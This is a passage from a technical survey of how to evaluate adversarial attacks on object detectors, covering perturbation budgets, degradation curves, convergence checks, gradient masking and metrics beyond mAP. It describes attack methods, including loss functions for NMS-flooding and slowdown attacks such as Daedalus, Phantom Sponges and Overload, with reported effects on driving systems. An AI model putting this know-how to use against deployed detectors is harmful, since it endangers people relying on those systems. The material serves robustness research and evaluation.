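Winter and colleagues found that people could hardly see perturbations with an average LPIPS below 0.2, while those above 0.3 had visible artefacts. By that standard, perturbations with a budget of 8 to 10 levels are hard to see, those at 16 levels are borderline, and those at 30 levels are plainly visible. They warn that the thresholds come only from their own observations and that setting proper ones would take an in-depth study.

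*RAID* does not call any of its perturbations imperceptible, because a low LPIPS score shows that the measured distortion is low, not that people can't see it. For scale, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* reports an LPIPS of 0.006 for resaving an image as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping it by two pixels and resizing it, both harmless edits. The attack at 8 levels changed images about as much as the crop did, though people could see the change in a minority of images when they looked closely.

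The visibility of a perturbation can vary widely between images at the same budget. CAA at ε = 30 had a mean LPIPS of 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13, and Winter and colleagues recommend judging visibility image by image. Texture is one reason for the variation. *VIP* (2025), another study of attacks on vision-language models, found that perturbations are most visible in flat, uniform regions. Its attack with no fixed budget produced better-looking images than the same attack with an L∞ budget of 0.2, or 51 levels.

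Winter and colleagues go further and argue that L∞ "completely fails" to model what people see. Their main example is OSFD, which had the lowest L∞ norm of the attacks they tested, at 7 levels. Its LPIPS was 0.19 when they computed it on YOLOv3, compared with 0.11 for EBAD at 10 levels, and they also thought the OSFD images looked worse.

Part of that gap probably comes from resizing. OSFD resizes the image before attacking it. Winter and colleagues measured the L∞ norm at that size, but resized the images back before measuring L2, SSIM and LPIPS. VOC photographs are at most about 500 by 500 pixels, so changing each pixel value by up to 7 levels cannot produce an L2 norm above about 6,060 on the 0–255 scale. Their average L2 norm for this version of OSFD is 8,256. The perturbation cannot account for the excess, which most likely comes from detail lost in resizing. That loss would raise LPIPS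 as well.

CAA is better evidence for their argument. At ε = 10, its average L∞ norm was 43.5, higher than EBAD's at ε = 30, but its LPIPS was only 0.13, compared with EBAD's 0.40. CAA's L∞ norm is high because a few pixels change a lot, while most of the image changes little. The L2 norms (4,797 for CAA and 12,339 for EBAD) match the LPIPS scores much better.

Winter and colleagues therefore suggest that L2 could be a better constraint. In their data, L2 and LPIPS rank the attacks in the same order, except that Phantom Sponges and CAA at ε = 30 swap places. But *Out-of-the-box* includes two attacks with the same average L2 norm whose LPIPS scores are 0.023 and 0.112. An attack that changed only 0.5 percent of the pixels scored 0.244. L2 is a better guide to visibility than L∞, but it doesn't replace a perceptual measure.

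### Searching for the smallest distortion

An evaluator can choose a level of damage, as DAG does, and look for the smallest perturbation that causes it, rather than fixing the budget and measuring the damage.

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that repeatedly runs the detector and takes a gradient step to raise its loss inside the predicted boxes. The user can have it stop either when the distortion reaches a chosen level or when a chosen share of the objects goes undetected. The second option finds the first distortion along the attack's path that meets the target, which may not be the smallest possible.

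Distortion here is 1 minus the normalised cross-correlation between the clean and attacked images. A uniform change in brightness does not affect it, but the same noise produces more distortion in an image with lower contrast. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 60 levels, noise uncorrelated with the image must have a root-mean-square size of about 29 levels to produce a distortion of 10 percent. If the standard deviation is 20, about 10 levels are enough.

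Pham and colleagues tested five sizes of YOLOv8 and report success rates above 80 percent at a distortion of 10 percent, with little gain from more distortion. By the calculation above, 10 percent is a large perturbation for an ordinary photograph. They counted only detections with a confidence of at least 0.75, so the attack only had to lower each score below that. Lower thresholds required more distortion for the same success rate.

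Their approach does show differences between models. For one picture of a bear, the distortion needed to fool the detector rose from 0.0004 on the smallest YOLOv8 model to 0.056 on the largest, roughly a twelvefold increase in root-mean-square terms. A fixed budget large enough to fool the largest model would have fooled all five and hidden this difference.

Minimum-distortion attacks on classifiers can produce a whole degradation curve at once. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, find the smallest perturbation that changes the label of each test image. The accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images whose smallest perturbation is larger than ε. If the smallest perturbations for five correctly classified images are 1, 3, 3, 6 and 12 levels, accuracy is 80 percent at a budget of 2, 40 percent at 4, 20 percent at 8 and zero at 16. Each of these values is only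 an upper bound, because a better search might find a smaller perturbation. A weak search therefore overestimates accuracy.

Scionis and colleagues argue for reporting whole curves over ε because rankings at a single ε are unstable. When they changed ε from the standard value, 17 defended classifiers on CIFAR-10 moved at least five places in the L2 ranking.

For a classifier, finding the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each image gives the accuracy at every budget ε. This shortcut is harder to use on detectors because an attack can partly succeed, for example by removing two of an image's five objects and lowering the scores of the others. The evaluator first has to define success, for instance as leaving no box with a confidence above 0.5. Even then, the smallest successful perturbations do not give mAP at each budget, since mAP also depends on the damage to images where the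 attack has not fully succeeded. Plotting mAP against ε therefore normally requires a separate attack at each value of ε.

### Steps, restarts and queries

An attack also has a computational budget. If this budget is too small, the attack cannot make full use of ε, and the attacked mAP is too high. Scionis and colleagues count every forward or backward pass through the model as one query. PGD with 40 steps therefore uses 80 queries per image, and ten random restarts raise this to 800. On the 5,000 COCO validation images, one point on the curve then requires 4 million passes.

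More queries can strengthen an attack that already uses thousands of them. Scionis and colleagues combined several attacks and compared them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks on classifiers. For perturbations measured by the sum of absolute changes (the L1 norm), their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of 13 defended models with 4,000 queries, and on all 13 with 12,000. However, some of the attacks in their combinations received only 100 to 200 of a possible 1,000 queries, because further steps rarely found a smaller perturbation.

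For detectors, Lébé and colleagues used 40 steps for PGD, 100 for DAG and 50 for TOG, enough for each attack to reach its budget on every model. Reaching the budget is a sensible minimum, but it does not prove that the attack has finished, because PGD can still raise the loss at the edge of the budget by changing the direction in which individual pixels move.

The number of steps an attack needs also varies between images. In an example from Pham and colleagues, removing every detection took 90 steps for a picture with separate objects and about 580 for one in which an orange overlapped a person. An evaluator who stopped at 100 steps would have counted the second attack as a failure, although the same method succeeds with more steps.

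The number of queries in a black-box attack affects both the resources it needs and whether it is practical, because an attacker who sends hundreds of images to someone else's system risks discovery. Nguyen and colleagues cite an evaluation in which DAG and RAP needed 50 to 100 queries per image, while Daedalus, a fabrication attack aimed at NMS, needed more than 600.

### Patches

A patch attack has no limit on how far it changes the pixels it covers, so its budget is the patch's area and placement. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 2.8 percent of a 300 by 300 image, but its L∞ norm can be as high as 255, and so can that of a patch half or twice as wide. A curve of mAP against patch area therefore cannot share a horizontal axis with a curve of mAP against ε. Winter and colleagues left patches out of their benchmark because their budget is so different from that of small changes across the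 whole image. An L0 norm would record a patch's area but not whether it lies on the object or beside it. For printed patches, the result also depends on distance, viewing angle, weather and light. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) controlled these conditions by comparing 23 physical attacks in a driving simulator.

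## Running a budget sweep and checking it

A budget sweep runs the same attack on the same images at a series of budgets, and the resulting mAP scores form a degradation curve. Most mistakes in a sweep make the detector look more robust than it is, because almost any error in an attack makes the attack weaker.

### The procedure

A sweep has seven steps:

1. Freeze the detector. Fix its weights, input size, confidence threshold and NMS settings, and switch the network to test mode, because some layers behave differently during training.
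2. Score the clean images, using exactly the images that the attack will use. This gives the point at ε = 0.
3. Choose the budgets. Include some very small ones and at least one so large that any detector should fail.
4. Run the attack at each budget until more steps no longer lower mAP.
5. Save the attacked images at their original size, in a lossless format such as PNG, and load them again. Measure the largest pixel change in the reloaded files.
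6. Score the reloaded images with the code that scored the clean ones.
7. Score the same images with random noise of equal size in place of the attack.

Freezing the model matters because a perturbation may work only on the exact model used to compute it. Winter and colleagues ran TOG's untargeted attack on its original YOLOv3, and mAP@50 fell from 78.7 to 1.9. On another implementation of YOLOv3, the attack reduced it only from 75.8 to 59.5. An evaluator who computed the attack on one implementation and scored it on another would badly underestimate the damage.

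A sweep needs very small budgets because an undefended network can fail almost immediately. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) attacked networks that label every pixel of an image. They measured performance with mean intersection over union (mIoU), which compares the predicted and true areas of each class over the whole test set. One undefended network fell from 77.2 to 36.9 at a budget of a quarter of a brightness level, to 8.6 at half a level and to 0.6 at one level. A sweep that started at 2 levels would have shown almost only zeros. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports that attacks at 8 levels made nearly all segmentation models fail completely, so the scores could not show which kinds of model are more reliable.

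Random noise used as a control can be smaller than the attack's perturbation even when both have the same budget ε. PGD pushes many pixel values to the edge of the budget, while noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has a root-mean-square size of only 0.58ε. Adding +ε or −ε at random to every pixel value is a fairer control. Another option is to shuffle the attack's own perturbation, as Xie and colleagues did for DAG.

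### A worked example

The following sweep is invented. The scores are COCO mAP, and the budgets are L∞ limits in brightness levels.

| Budget ε | mAP | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0% |
| 1 | 30 | 25% |
| 2 | 14 | 65% |
| 4 | 4 | 90% |
| 8 | 1 | 97.5% |

One way to summarise the curve is the half-loss budget, at which the detector has lost half of its clean mAP. Here that means a score of 20, which lies between ε = 1 and ε = 2. A straight line between those two points gives

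1 + (30 − 20) / (30 − 14) ≈ 1.6

Another summary is the area under the curve. Each interval contributes its width times the average of the scores at its two ends:

1 × 35 + 1 × 22 + 2 × 9 + 4 × 2.5 = 85

A detector unharmed by the attack would have an area of 8 × 40 = 320, so this one has about 27 percent of that.

The half-loss budget and the area both depend on which budgets are tested. The half-loss budget would have been 2.2 if the evaluator had tested only 0, 4 and 8, and 4.1 with only 0 and 8. The area would be 47 percent if the sweep stopped at 4, and 14 percent if it continued to 16 and mAP was zero there. Areas are therefore comparable only between sweeps over the same range.

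The choice of summary can also change which of two detectors appears more robust. Suppose the detector above is A, and detector B scores 55, 33, 15, 4 and 1 at the same five budgets.

| Summary | A | B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP at ε = 2 | 14 | 15 | B |
| Relative drop at ε = 2 | 65% | 73% | A |
| Half-loss budget | 1.6 | 1.3 | A |
| Area, as a share of an unharmed detector's | 27% | 22% | A |

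B's absolute mAP is at least as high as A's at every budget, but only because it started higher. The 2020 paper *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* argues that absolute scores are not a reasonable way to compare the robustness of models, and instead divides the attacked score by the clean one. Someone choosing a detector for use under attack may still care more about the absolute score, because a useless detector can have a small relative drop, such as 20 percent when its mAP falls from 5 to 4.

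The half-loss budget leaves out everything after the halfway point. Two detectors can share a value of 1.6 even if one fails completely at ε = 2 and the other still has a third of its mAP at ε = 8. The area includes the later part of the curve, but half of its width comes from the interval from 4 to 8, where A has almost no mAP left. It is best to publish the whole table of scores along with any summary.

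The ranking of detectors can also change with the budget, as it does for classifiers. On KITTI, Lébé and colleagues compared LipSSD with SLipSSD, a less tightly constrained variant. SLipSSD had the higher clean mAP@50 (80.0 against 76.8) and was still slightly ahead under TOG's vanishing attack with an L2 budget of 1 (76.3 against 75.9). At a budget of 3, SLipSSD scored 43.2 and LipSSD scored 64.9.

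### Checking that the attack has converged

As the budget ε grows, PGD's steps still have to cover at least 2ε in total. With a step size of 2 levels and 10 steps, no pixel value can move more than 20 levels from its starting point. If the attack starts from the clean image, its results at budgets of 20, 24 and 32 are identical, and the curve goes flat because of the step limit rather than the detector. With a random start, much of the starting noise remains in the final image.

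One solution is to scale the step size with the budget. With a step of ε/4, ten steps cover 2.5ε. But large steps are coarse, so it is often better to take more small ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the rule that the number of steps needed grows with the budget and shrinks as the step size grows. The paper is a widely used checklist for testing defences, written mainly with classifiers in mind.

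*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack improves. It reports that at a budget of 8/255 on standard image classification datasets, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps at a step size of 1, though it cites a case that needed a million. For a detector, the check is most informative at budgets where mAP is falling steeply. If mAP is already close to zero, doubling the steps can't lower it much further.

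*SemSegBench & DetecBench* used 20 steps for all of its attacks, arguing that earlier work has shown this to be enough, especially for comparing models. The comparison is reasonable only if a weak attack overestimates every model's robustness by a similar amount, and segmentation results from Croce and colleagues suggest that it doesn't. They compared CosPGD, an earlier attack, with SEA, their own combination of three attacks, each with 300 steps. The table gives mIoU for one of their adversarially trained networks on VOC.

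| Budget in levels | CosPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| 4 | 65.6 | 64.9 |
| 8 | 47.3 | 34.6 |
| 12 | 26.4 | 5.5 |

CosPGD and SEA give nearly the same result at a budget of 4 levels, but their results are 21 points apart at 12 levels. Using the weaker attack therefore changes the shape of the curve as well as its height. The interpolated half-loss budget is 9.8 levels with CosPGD and 7.6 with SEA.

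SEA used three times as many steps in total, but this explains little of the gap, because one of its three attacks reached 6.7 at 12 levels on its own. The main difference was the loss. With ordinary cross-entropy, pixels that the network already mislabels have the largest gradients, so Croce and colleagues chose losses that ignore those pixels or give them less weight. For detectors, DAG similarly drops boxes that already have the wrong label.

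Croce and colleagues also found that an attack at a fixed budget sometimes got stuck. They instead ran the first 30 percent of the steps at twice the budget, the next 30 percent at 1.5 times the budget, and the rest at the budget itself, shrinking the perturbation to fit each time the budget dropped. For the same total number of steps, this beat both a single long run and three random restarts in almost every case. The idea would suit a detector sweep that runs from the largest budget down, because each attack could start from the previous perturbation.

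### Signs of a failed attack

The true worst-case mAP can never rise as the budget grows. Any perturbation allowed at a budget of 2 is also allowed at 4, so the attacker can do at least as much damage with the larger budget. Measured mAP may still rise by a few tenths of a point, because the attack optimizes a loss and not mAP itself. A clear rise means the attack failed at the larger budget. The evaluator can rerun the attack at that budget, starting from the perturbation found at the smaller one, but should also find out why it failed.

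The mAP curve should also fall to nearly zero at large budgets. Carlini and colleagues point out that with an L∞ budget of half the pixel scale, about 128 levels, an attacker can turn any image plain grey. A detector gives the same output for every plain grey image of the same size, so its mAP on them must be close to zero. If mAP is still clearly above zero at that budget, the attack isn't working.

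One possible reason is gradient masking, in which damaging perturbations exist but the detector's gradients are missing, tiny or too noisy for the attack to follow. Rounding during preprocessing can cause it, because the gradient of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) notes that defenders can cause masking unintentionally, and argues that much reported progress against white-box attacks was illusory. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a subtler problem, in which gradients are available but one part of the attack's loss outweighs another and leads the attack in a poor direction.

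A curve that reaches zero is only weak evidence of a good attack. Croce and colleagues took the fall to zero at large budgets as a sign that their gradients were valid, but the optimisation still got stuck at smaller budgets. CosPGD's curve also keeps falling, but it is much too high at intermediate budgets.

Comparing white-box with black-box attacks is a stronger test. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack that lowers mAP further is a sign that the gradients are misleading. Carlini and colleagues suggest three attacks that do not use the model's gradients:

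- estimate a useful direction from changes in the model's output scores
- compute perturbations on a similar, undefended model and try them on the defended one
- try at least 10,000 random perturbations per image

They also advise looking at individual images. The gradient-based attack should rarely fail on an image where one of the other attacks succeeds. The random search takes a lot of computation for detectors, with a million forward passes for just 100 images, but a small sample is enough to reveal a serious fault.

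### Combining several attacks

No single attack is the strongest on every image, so evaluators often run several. For a classifier, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. This works because a classifier's accuracy is an average of per-image results.

mAP doesn't separate in this way, because it ranks the boxes from all images in one list. Suppose a test set has two images and one class. The detector finds the single car in image 1 with a confidence of 0.6 and the three cars in image 2 with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A vanishing attack on image 1 removes its only box. A fabrication attack leaves that box alone but adds three false ones, all with confidences above 0.9. Neither attack has any effect on image 2.

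| Attack on image 1 | AP on image 1 alone | AP on both images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Vanishing | 0 | 0.75 |
| Fabrication | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The vanishing attack is worse for the detector on image 1 alone, but the fabrication attack is worse over both images because its false boxes rank above all the correct ones, including those in image 2. Choosing the most damaging attack for each image separately would therefore miss the lowest mAP. The figures use the smoothed precision that most evaluation code applies.

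Finding the true minimum mAP would mean trying every way of assigning an attack to each image, which for three attacks and 5,000 images is 3 to the power of 5,000 combinations. mIoU has the same problem, so Croce and colleagues approximated its minimum. They started with the attack that gave the lowest score over the whole test set. They then went through the images in random order, switching an image to another attack whenever that lowered the overall score, and repeated this until no switch helped, usually after 5 to 10 rounds. The method needs no further passes through the network. It would be slower for mAP because each trial switch changes the ranking of boxes, whereas for mIoU only a few totals have to be updated.

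*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) chooses the most successful attack for each image by that image's own score. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* uses each detector's lowest mAP over the whole dataset, from either BIM or PGD, as its "reliability measure". But PGD is BIM with a random start, and Carlini and colleagues warn that running both is less useful than running one of them alongside a different kind of attack. For a detector, a more varied set would include an untargeted attack, a vanishing attack, and separate attacks on the classification and localisation losses.

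The result is only an upper bound on the detector's robustness, however the evaluator combines the attacks. Each attack finds one perturbation per image among those the budget allows, and another might do more damage. A score of 14 at ε = 2 therefore means that the worst-case mAP is at most 14. Establishing a lower bound requires a mathematical proof.

### Rounding and resizing

Saving an attacked image rounds its pixel values to whole brightness levels. This hardly affects attacks with a budget of 8 levels, since most of PGD's changes are large, but it matters more at smaller budgets. At a budget of 0.25 levels, rounding restores the clean image exactly, so the result Croce and colleagues found at that budget applies only to an attacker who can feed decimal values to the network. An evaluator who includes budgets below 1 level should keep the images in decimal form and say so in the report.

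Some code cuts off the decimals instead of rounding when it converts pixel values to whole numbers. A budget of 0.031 on the 0–1 scale is 7.9 levels, so a pixel with a clean value of 120 can end up at 127.9 or 112.1. Cutting off the decimals gives 127 and 112, which turns changes of equal size into +7 and −8. Saving as JPEG is worse, because the compression alters the perturbation and can push pixel values beyond the budget.

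Resizing can undo most of an attack's effect. Winter and colleagues ran AFOG on DETR with the VOC 2007 test set and an L∞ budget of 30 levels. Their DETR had an mAP@50 of 80.3 on clean images. AFOG resizes each image before attacking it, and at that size the attack reduced mAP@50 to 13.2, a relative drop of about 84 percent. When they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, mAP@50 was 66.6, a relative drop of about 17 percent.

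The likely cause is that resizing mixes neighbouring pixels. If one pixel has changed by +30 and the next by −30, their average hasn't changed. An adversarial perturbation often has this kind of fine pattern, while the objects in the picture are much larger and survive the resizing.

The relevant score depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who can alter the pixels just before they enter the network can reduce the score to 13.2, while one who can only supply an image file would get 66.6 with these perturbations. Winter and colleagues left AFOG out of their main benchmark because of this result. However, an attacker who supplies an image file and expects the resizing can push the score below 66.6 by including the resizing in the gradient computation. An evaluator can measure this case by adding the perturbation to the image at its original size and computing gradients through the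 detector's resizing step.

### Small test sets

Attacks are slow, so many evaluators use only some of the test images. Winter and colleagues point out that OSFD was tested on only 2,000 images from VOC 2012. Lébé and colleagues used 1,000 random images for the attacks on LARD, a dataset of airport runways whose test set has about 52,000.

In the paper's main results for LARD, the attacked mAP@50 comes from 1,000 images and the clean mAP@50 from the full test set. The paper notes that the clean score is different on the smaller set, so the curves in its appendix start from different values than those in the main table. Any drop calculated from that table is therefore partly due to the change of images. Scoring the detector on the same 1,000 images without the attack avoids this and takes very little compute.

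Small samples are a particular problem for mAP because every class counts equally. A sample of 500 COCO images contains about 3,500 objects in 80 classes, and some rare classes may appear only once or twice. If a class has two objects and the attack hides one, its AP can fall by 50 points and mAP by about 0.6. To estimate the uncertainty, an evaluator can draw many samples of the same size from the tested images, allowing repeats, and recompute mAP for each. Using the same images at every budget and for every detector makes the differences between scores more reliable than the scores themselves.

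### Adaptive attacks on defended detectors

An adaptive attack is one the evaluator designs for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. Carlini and colleagues consider this the most important part of testing a defence and say other attacks are "of very limited utility". Existing attacks come with settings that suit existing models, so they may fail on a new defence because of problems a real attacker could easily fix.

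The attack has to run through the whole defended system, including any filter in front of the detector. If a filter has no usable gradient, the evaluator can often replace it with an approximation. For example, a filter that removes noise returns nearly the same image it received, so the attack can run the real filter in the forward pass and treat it as if it did nothing in the backward pass. If the defence makes random changes to the image, the evaluator should average the gradient over many random draws at each step. Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing the randomness to a single draw as a test. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault.

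The attack's loss may need to change too. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines classifiers with extra "dummy" classes, which are easy targets for an attack but don't make the final output wrong. Standard attacks such as AutoAttack only push another class's score above the correct one's, so they stop once a dummy class scores highest, and the evaluator overestimates the system's robustness. The same problem could arise with a detector if an attack lowers the scores of candidate boxes that the defence later restores. The loss should therefore measure errors in the final output as closely as possible.

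Evidence on defended detectors comes mainly from work on patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. SAC, which uses a trained network to find and remove patches, was easy to bypass, but PAD, which looks for regions that don't match their surroundings, remained robust. The paper also reports that DIFFender resisted adaptive attacks better than NutNet, and attributes this to the randomness of DIFFender's diffusion model, which makes adaptive attacks harder to train. That result is less convincing than PAD's, because an attack that is hard to train may just need more gradient samples per step, and a later evaluator with more computing power could find the defence much weaker.

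## What mAP does not show

Even a sweep with a strong attack and careful scoring can miss some of the damage, because mAP depends only on which boxes are correct and how they rank. In the earlier example, a detector found three of four cars, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for an AP of 0.75. One false box at 0.95 lowered the AP to about 0.56, but a hundred false boxes at 0.5 would leave it at 0.75, because they rank below all three correct boxes. A user shown every box with confidence of at least 0.5 would see 103 boxes for four cars.

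Low-scoring false boxes lower AP only if a correct box ranks below them. Suppose a detector finds all four cars, the last with a score of 0.4, and no false box ranks above any of them, so AP is 1. If a hundred false boxes then rank above the fourth car but below the other three, the fourth car adds 0.25 × 4/104, or about 0.01, instead of 0.25, and AP falls to 0.76.

An attack can also lower the confidence scores without changing their order. If it halves them to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, AP is still 0.75, but a braking system that acts only on boxes scoring at least 0.5 would discard all three.

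mAP registers this loss only if the evaluator discards low-scoring boxes before scoring. With SSD's confidence threshold of 0.01, the halved scores give an AP of 0.75, and with a threshold of 0.5 they give zero. Published attack studies use very different thresholds, including 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so an attacked mAP is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports the threshold. Precision and recall at the threshold of the deployed system show what its users would get.

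### Telling lost objects from wrong labels

Winter and colleagues add two measures to mAP, both at an IoU threshold of 0.5. APloc is AP with all classes merged into one, so a box in the right place counts as correct whatever its label. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of all real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. For each real object, the evaluator checks the label of the highest-scoring box that meets the overlap threshold.

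The following table applies both measures to the four cars. The false boxes are all labelled "car" and lie away from the real ones.

| Change to the output | AP for "car" | APloc | CSR | Correct and false boxes at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75% | 3 and 0 |
| Third box relabelled "truck" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 50% | 2 and 1 |
| Third box removed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 2 and 0 |
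| One false box at 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 75% | 3 and 1 |
| A hundred false boxes at 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 75% | 3 and 100 |
| A hundred false boxes at 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75% | 3 and 100 |
| All scores halved | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75% | 0 and 0 |

AP for "car" is the same whether the third box has the wrong label or is missing, but APloc differs between the two cases. CSR does not, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of localisation failures. Its denominator includes every real object, so a missed object counts as a failure just as a mislabelled one does. CSR is therefore best read together with APloc. The hundred low-scoring boxes and the halved scores affect neither measure and show up only in the counts in the last column.

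Winter and colleagues computed all three measures for YOLOv3 on the VOC 2007 test set. The table gives relative drops from clean scores of 75.8 for mAP@50, 79.6 for APloc and 85.8 for CSR.

| Attack | mAP@50 | APloc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 30 (mislabelling) | 74.5% | 19.5% | 51.0% |
| CAA, ε = 30 (mislabelling) | 92.1% | 52.1% | 67.8% |
| OSFD (untargeted) | 91.3% | 93.5% | 70.2% |
| Phantom Sponges (fabrication) | 16.0% | 10.1% | 11.4% |

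EBAD left most boxes in place but changed their labels, so CSR fell much further than APloc. mAP@50 fell further still, probably because a wrong label counts as two errors. The object is missed in its true class, and the box is a false positive in another class.

CAA and OSFD look equally strong by mAP@50, but OSFD reduced APloc far more. OSFD's other scores suggest that missed objects account for only part of this damage. A CSR drop of 70.2 percent leaves about 26 percent of objects correctly found and labelled, while APloc fell to about 5. If the detector still found at least 26 percent of the objects, its average precision over that range of recall can't have been much above 5/26, or about 0.2, so many false boxes must have ranked above the correct ones.

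### Success rates and error rates

Many papers report an attack success rate instead of mAP, but they define success differently. Winter and colleagues collected several versions:

- EBAD's rate is the share of images in which the chosen object gets the target label, in a box with an IoU above 0.3.
- ASC, a vanishing attack, treats a detection as correct only if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence is above a threshold that depends on the detector.
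- ShiftAttack's rate is the share of objects that have lost every correct box but still have a misplaced box with the right label.

*You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), a paper on adversarial patches, uses another rule for attacks that move boxes, which succeed if the best box with the correct class has an IoU below 0.5. In one example, an attack on a picture of a person left an IoU of 0.4998, which barely counts as a success.

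Suppose an attack shifts the box around a stop sign until its IoU is 0.45, without changing the label or the high confidence. The patch paper's rule would count this as a success, and the detection would no longer be correct under ASC's rule. EBAD's rule would count it as a failure because the label is still right. Success rates measured under different rules therefore can't be compared. The denominators also differ, since some rates are per image and others per object.

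Nguyen and colleagues list false-positive and false-negative rates among the common measures as well. For detectors, these usually mean

false-positive rate = false boxes / all predicted boxes

false-negative rate = missed objects / all real objects

Here, the false-positive rate is 1 minus precision, and the false-negative rate is 1 minus recall. In most other fields, the false-positive rate is the share of actual negatives that a test wrongly marks as positive. Object detection has no natural count of negatives, because a detector could draw a box in almost any empty part of the image.

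Both rates depend on the confidence threshold. If a detector outputs a hundred false boxes with confidence 0.5 and three correct boxes with higher confidence, the false-positive rate is 97 percent at a threshold of 0.5 and zero at 0.6. The false-positive rate can also be high without an attack. If SSD outputs its full 200 boxes for a clean COCO image with seven objects, at least 193 (96.5 percent) are false. A false-positive rate under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the rate on clean images at the same threshold.

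### Flooding non-maximum suppression

Some attacks aim at the post-processing that follows the network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, presented a fabrication attack that stops NMS from deleting near-copies. For every box in the attacked classes, the attacker lowers this loss:

(confidence − 1)² + (box area / image area)²

The first term keeps the boxes above the confidence threshold. The second shrinks them until they no longer overlap, so NMS deletes none of them. Shrinking also makes boxes on real objects incorrect, since a 20-by-20-pixel box inside a 100-by-100-pixel object has an IoU of only 0.04.

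Wang and colleagues tested YOLOv3 with an objectness threshold of 0.5. The false-positive rate was at least 90 percent at the weakest attack setting and reached 99.9 percent at stronger ones. mAP, measured separately at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, fell from 45–59 to 0–17.8. These mAP figures are rough because many come from only 10 COCO images. Ten images contain about 70 objects, fewer than COCO's 80 classes. Each perturbation took about 22 minutes to compute, which may explain the small samples.

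mAP also does not measure the extra time needed to process many boxes. If NMS deletes no duplicates, it has to compare every pair of boxes, so n boxes require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 3,160 comparisons for 80 boxes and about 184 million for 19,200.

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, used this to slow detectors down. Their loss has three terms. One raises the number of boxes entering NMS, another shrinks those boxes, and the third preserves the original detections so that the attack is harder to notice. They trained one universal perturbation on 1,500 driving images and tested it on 500 others. The table gives their averages for YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5, with a confidence threshold of 0.25.

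| Setting | Boxes entering NMS | NMS time | Original detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| L2 budget 30, detections preserved | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| L2 budget 70, no preservation term | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

On video, the stronger setting lowered the detector's speed from about 40 frames per second to 16. Random noise at the same budgets did not slow NMS. Shapira and colleagues call the worst-case running time factorial, but they describe each round as removing one box, which gives the quadratic count above.

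Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, measured NMS directly and also found quadratic growth, once there were enough boxes to outweigh fixed costs. They estimated the time as

time ≈ s × (C² + B × C)

where C is the number of boxes entering NMS, B is the number that survive, and s is a constant. B can't exceed C, so keeping every box at most doubles the time. They concluded that an attacker can ignore overlap and simply raise the confidence of as many boxes as possible. Their attack does this and directs more of the perturbation to parts of the image with few detections.

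On a Jetson NX, a small computer for devices such as robots, an attack raised the median processing time for YOLOv5s from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds per image. In a pipeline test, the speed fell from 43.5 to 4.3 frames per second when every image was attacked, and to 12.3 when a quarter were. The slowdown varies with the hardware, and on an A100, a data-centre chip, the time per image rose only from 16 to 54 milliseconds. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) cites SlowTrack, a similar attack on camera-based driving systems that raised the vehicle crash rate to 95 percent.

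mAP is a poor guide to the strength of these attacks. Chen and colleagues list an mAP@50 below 0.001 for both Overload and Daedalus, although Overload produced about 20,000 boxes and Daedalus about 1,500. They warn against reading too much into the comparison, since the attacks had different goals and limits. Under Overload, the detector's predictions still had a recall of 44 percent relative to those on the clean images. This resembles the hundred false boxes at 0.95 in the car example, where the detector still finds the objects but AP is close to zero.

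Phantom Sponges is closer to the case with a hundred false boxes at 0.5. Its loss raises a box's score only until the score passes the confidence threshold of 0.25, so many of the false boxes probably score just above the threshold and below most of the correct boxes. Overload's loss keeps raising the objectness of boxes that have already passed the threshold. This difference could explain why Phantom Sponges lowered YOLOv3's mAP@50 by only 16 percent in Winter and colleagues' tests.

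The attack may also have worked badly on Winter and colleagues' detector. They attribute the small drop to the attack's aim of preserving the original detections, but they gave the preservation term no weight. With the same setting on VOC images, Shapira and colleagues found that YOLOv5s kept only 3.7 percent of its original detections. Even when a perturbation trained on YOLOv5s failed to flood NMS on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, only 10 and 5 percent of the original detections remained, respectively. These results suggest a much larger drop in mAP@50 than the 16 percent that Winter and colleagues found. They report neither the number of boxes entering NMS nor its running time, so it is impossible to tell whether the attack failed or flooded NMS without lowering mAP much.

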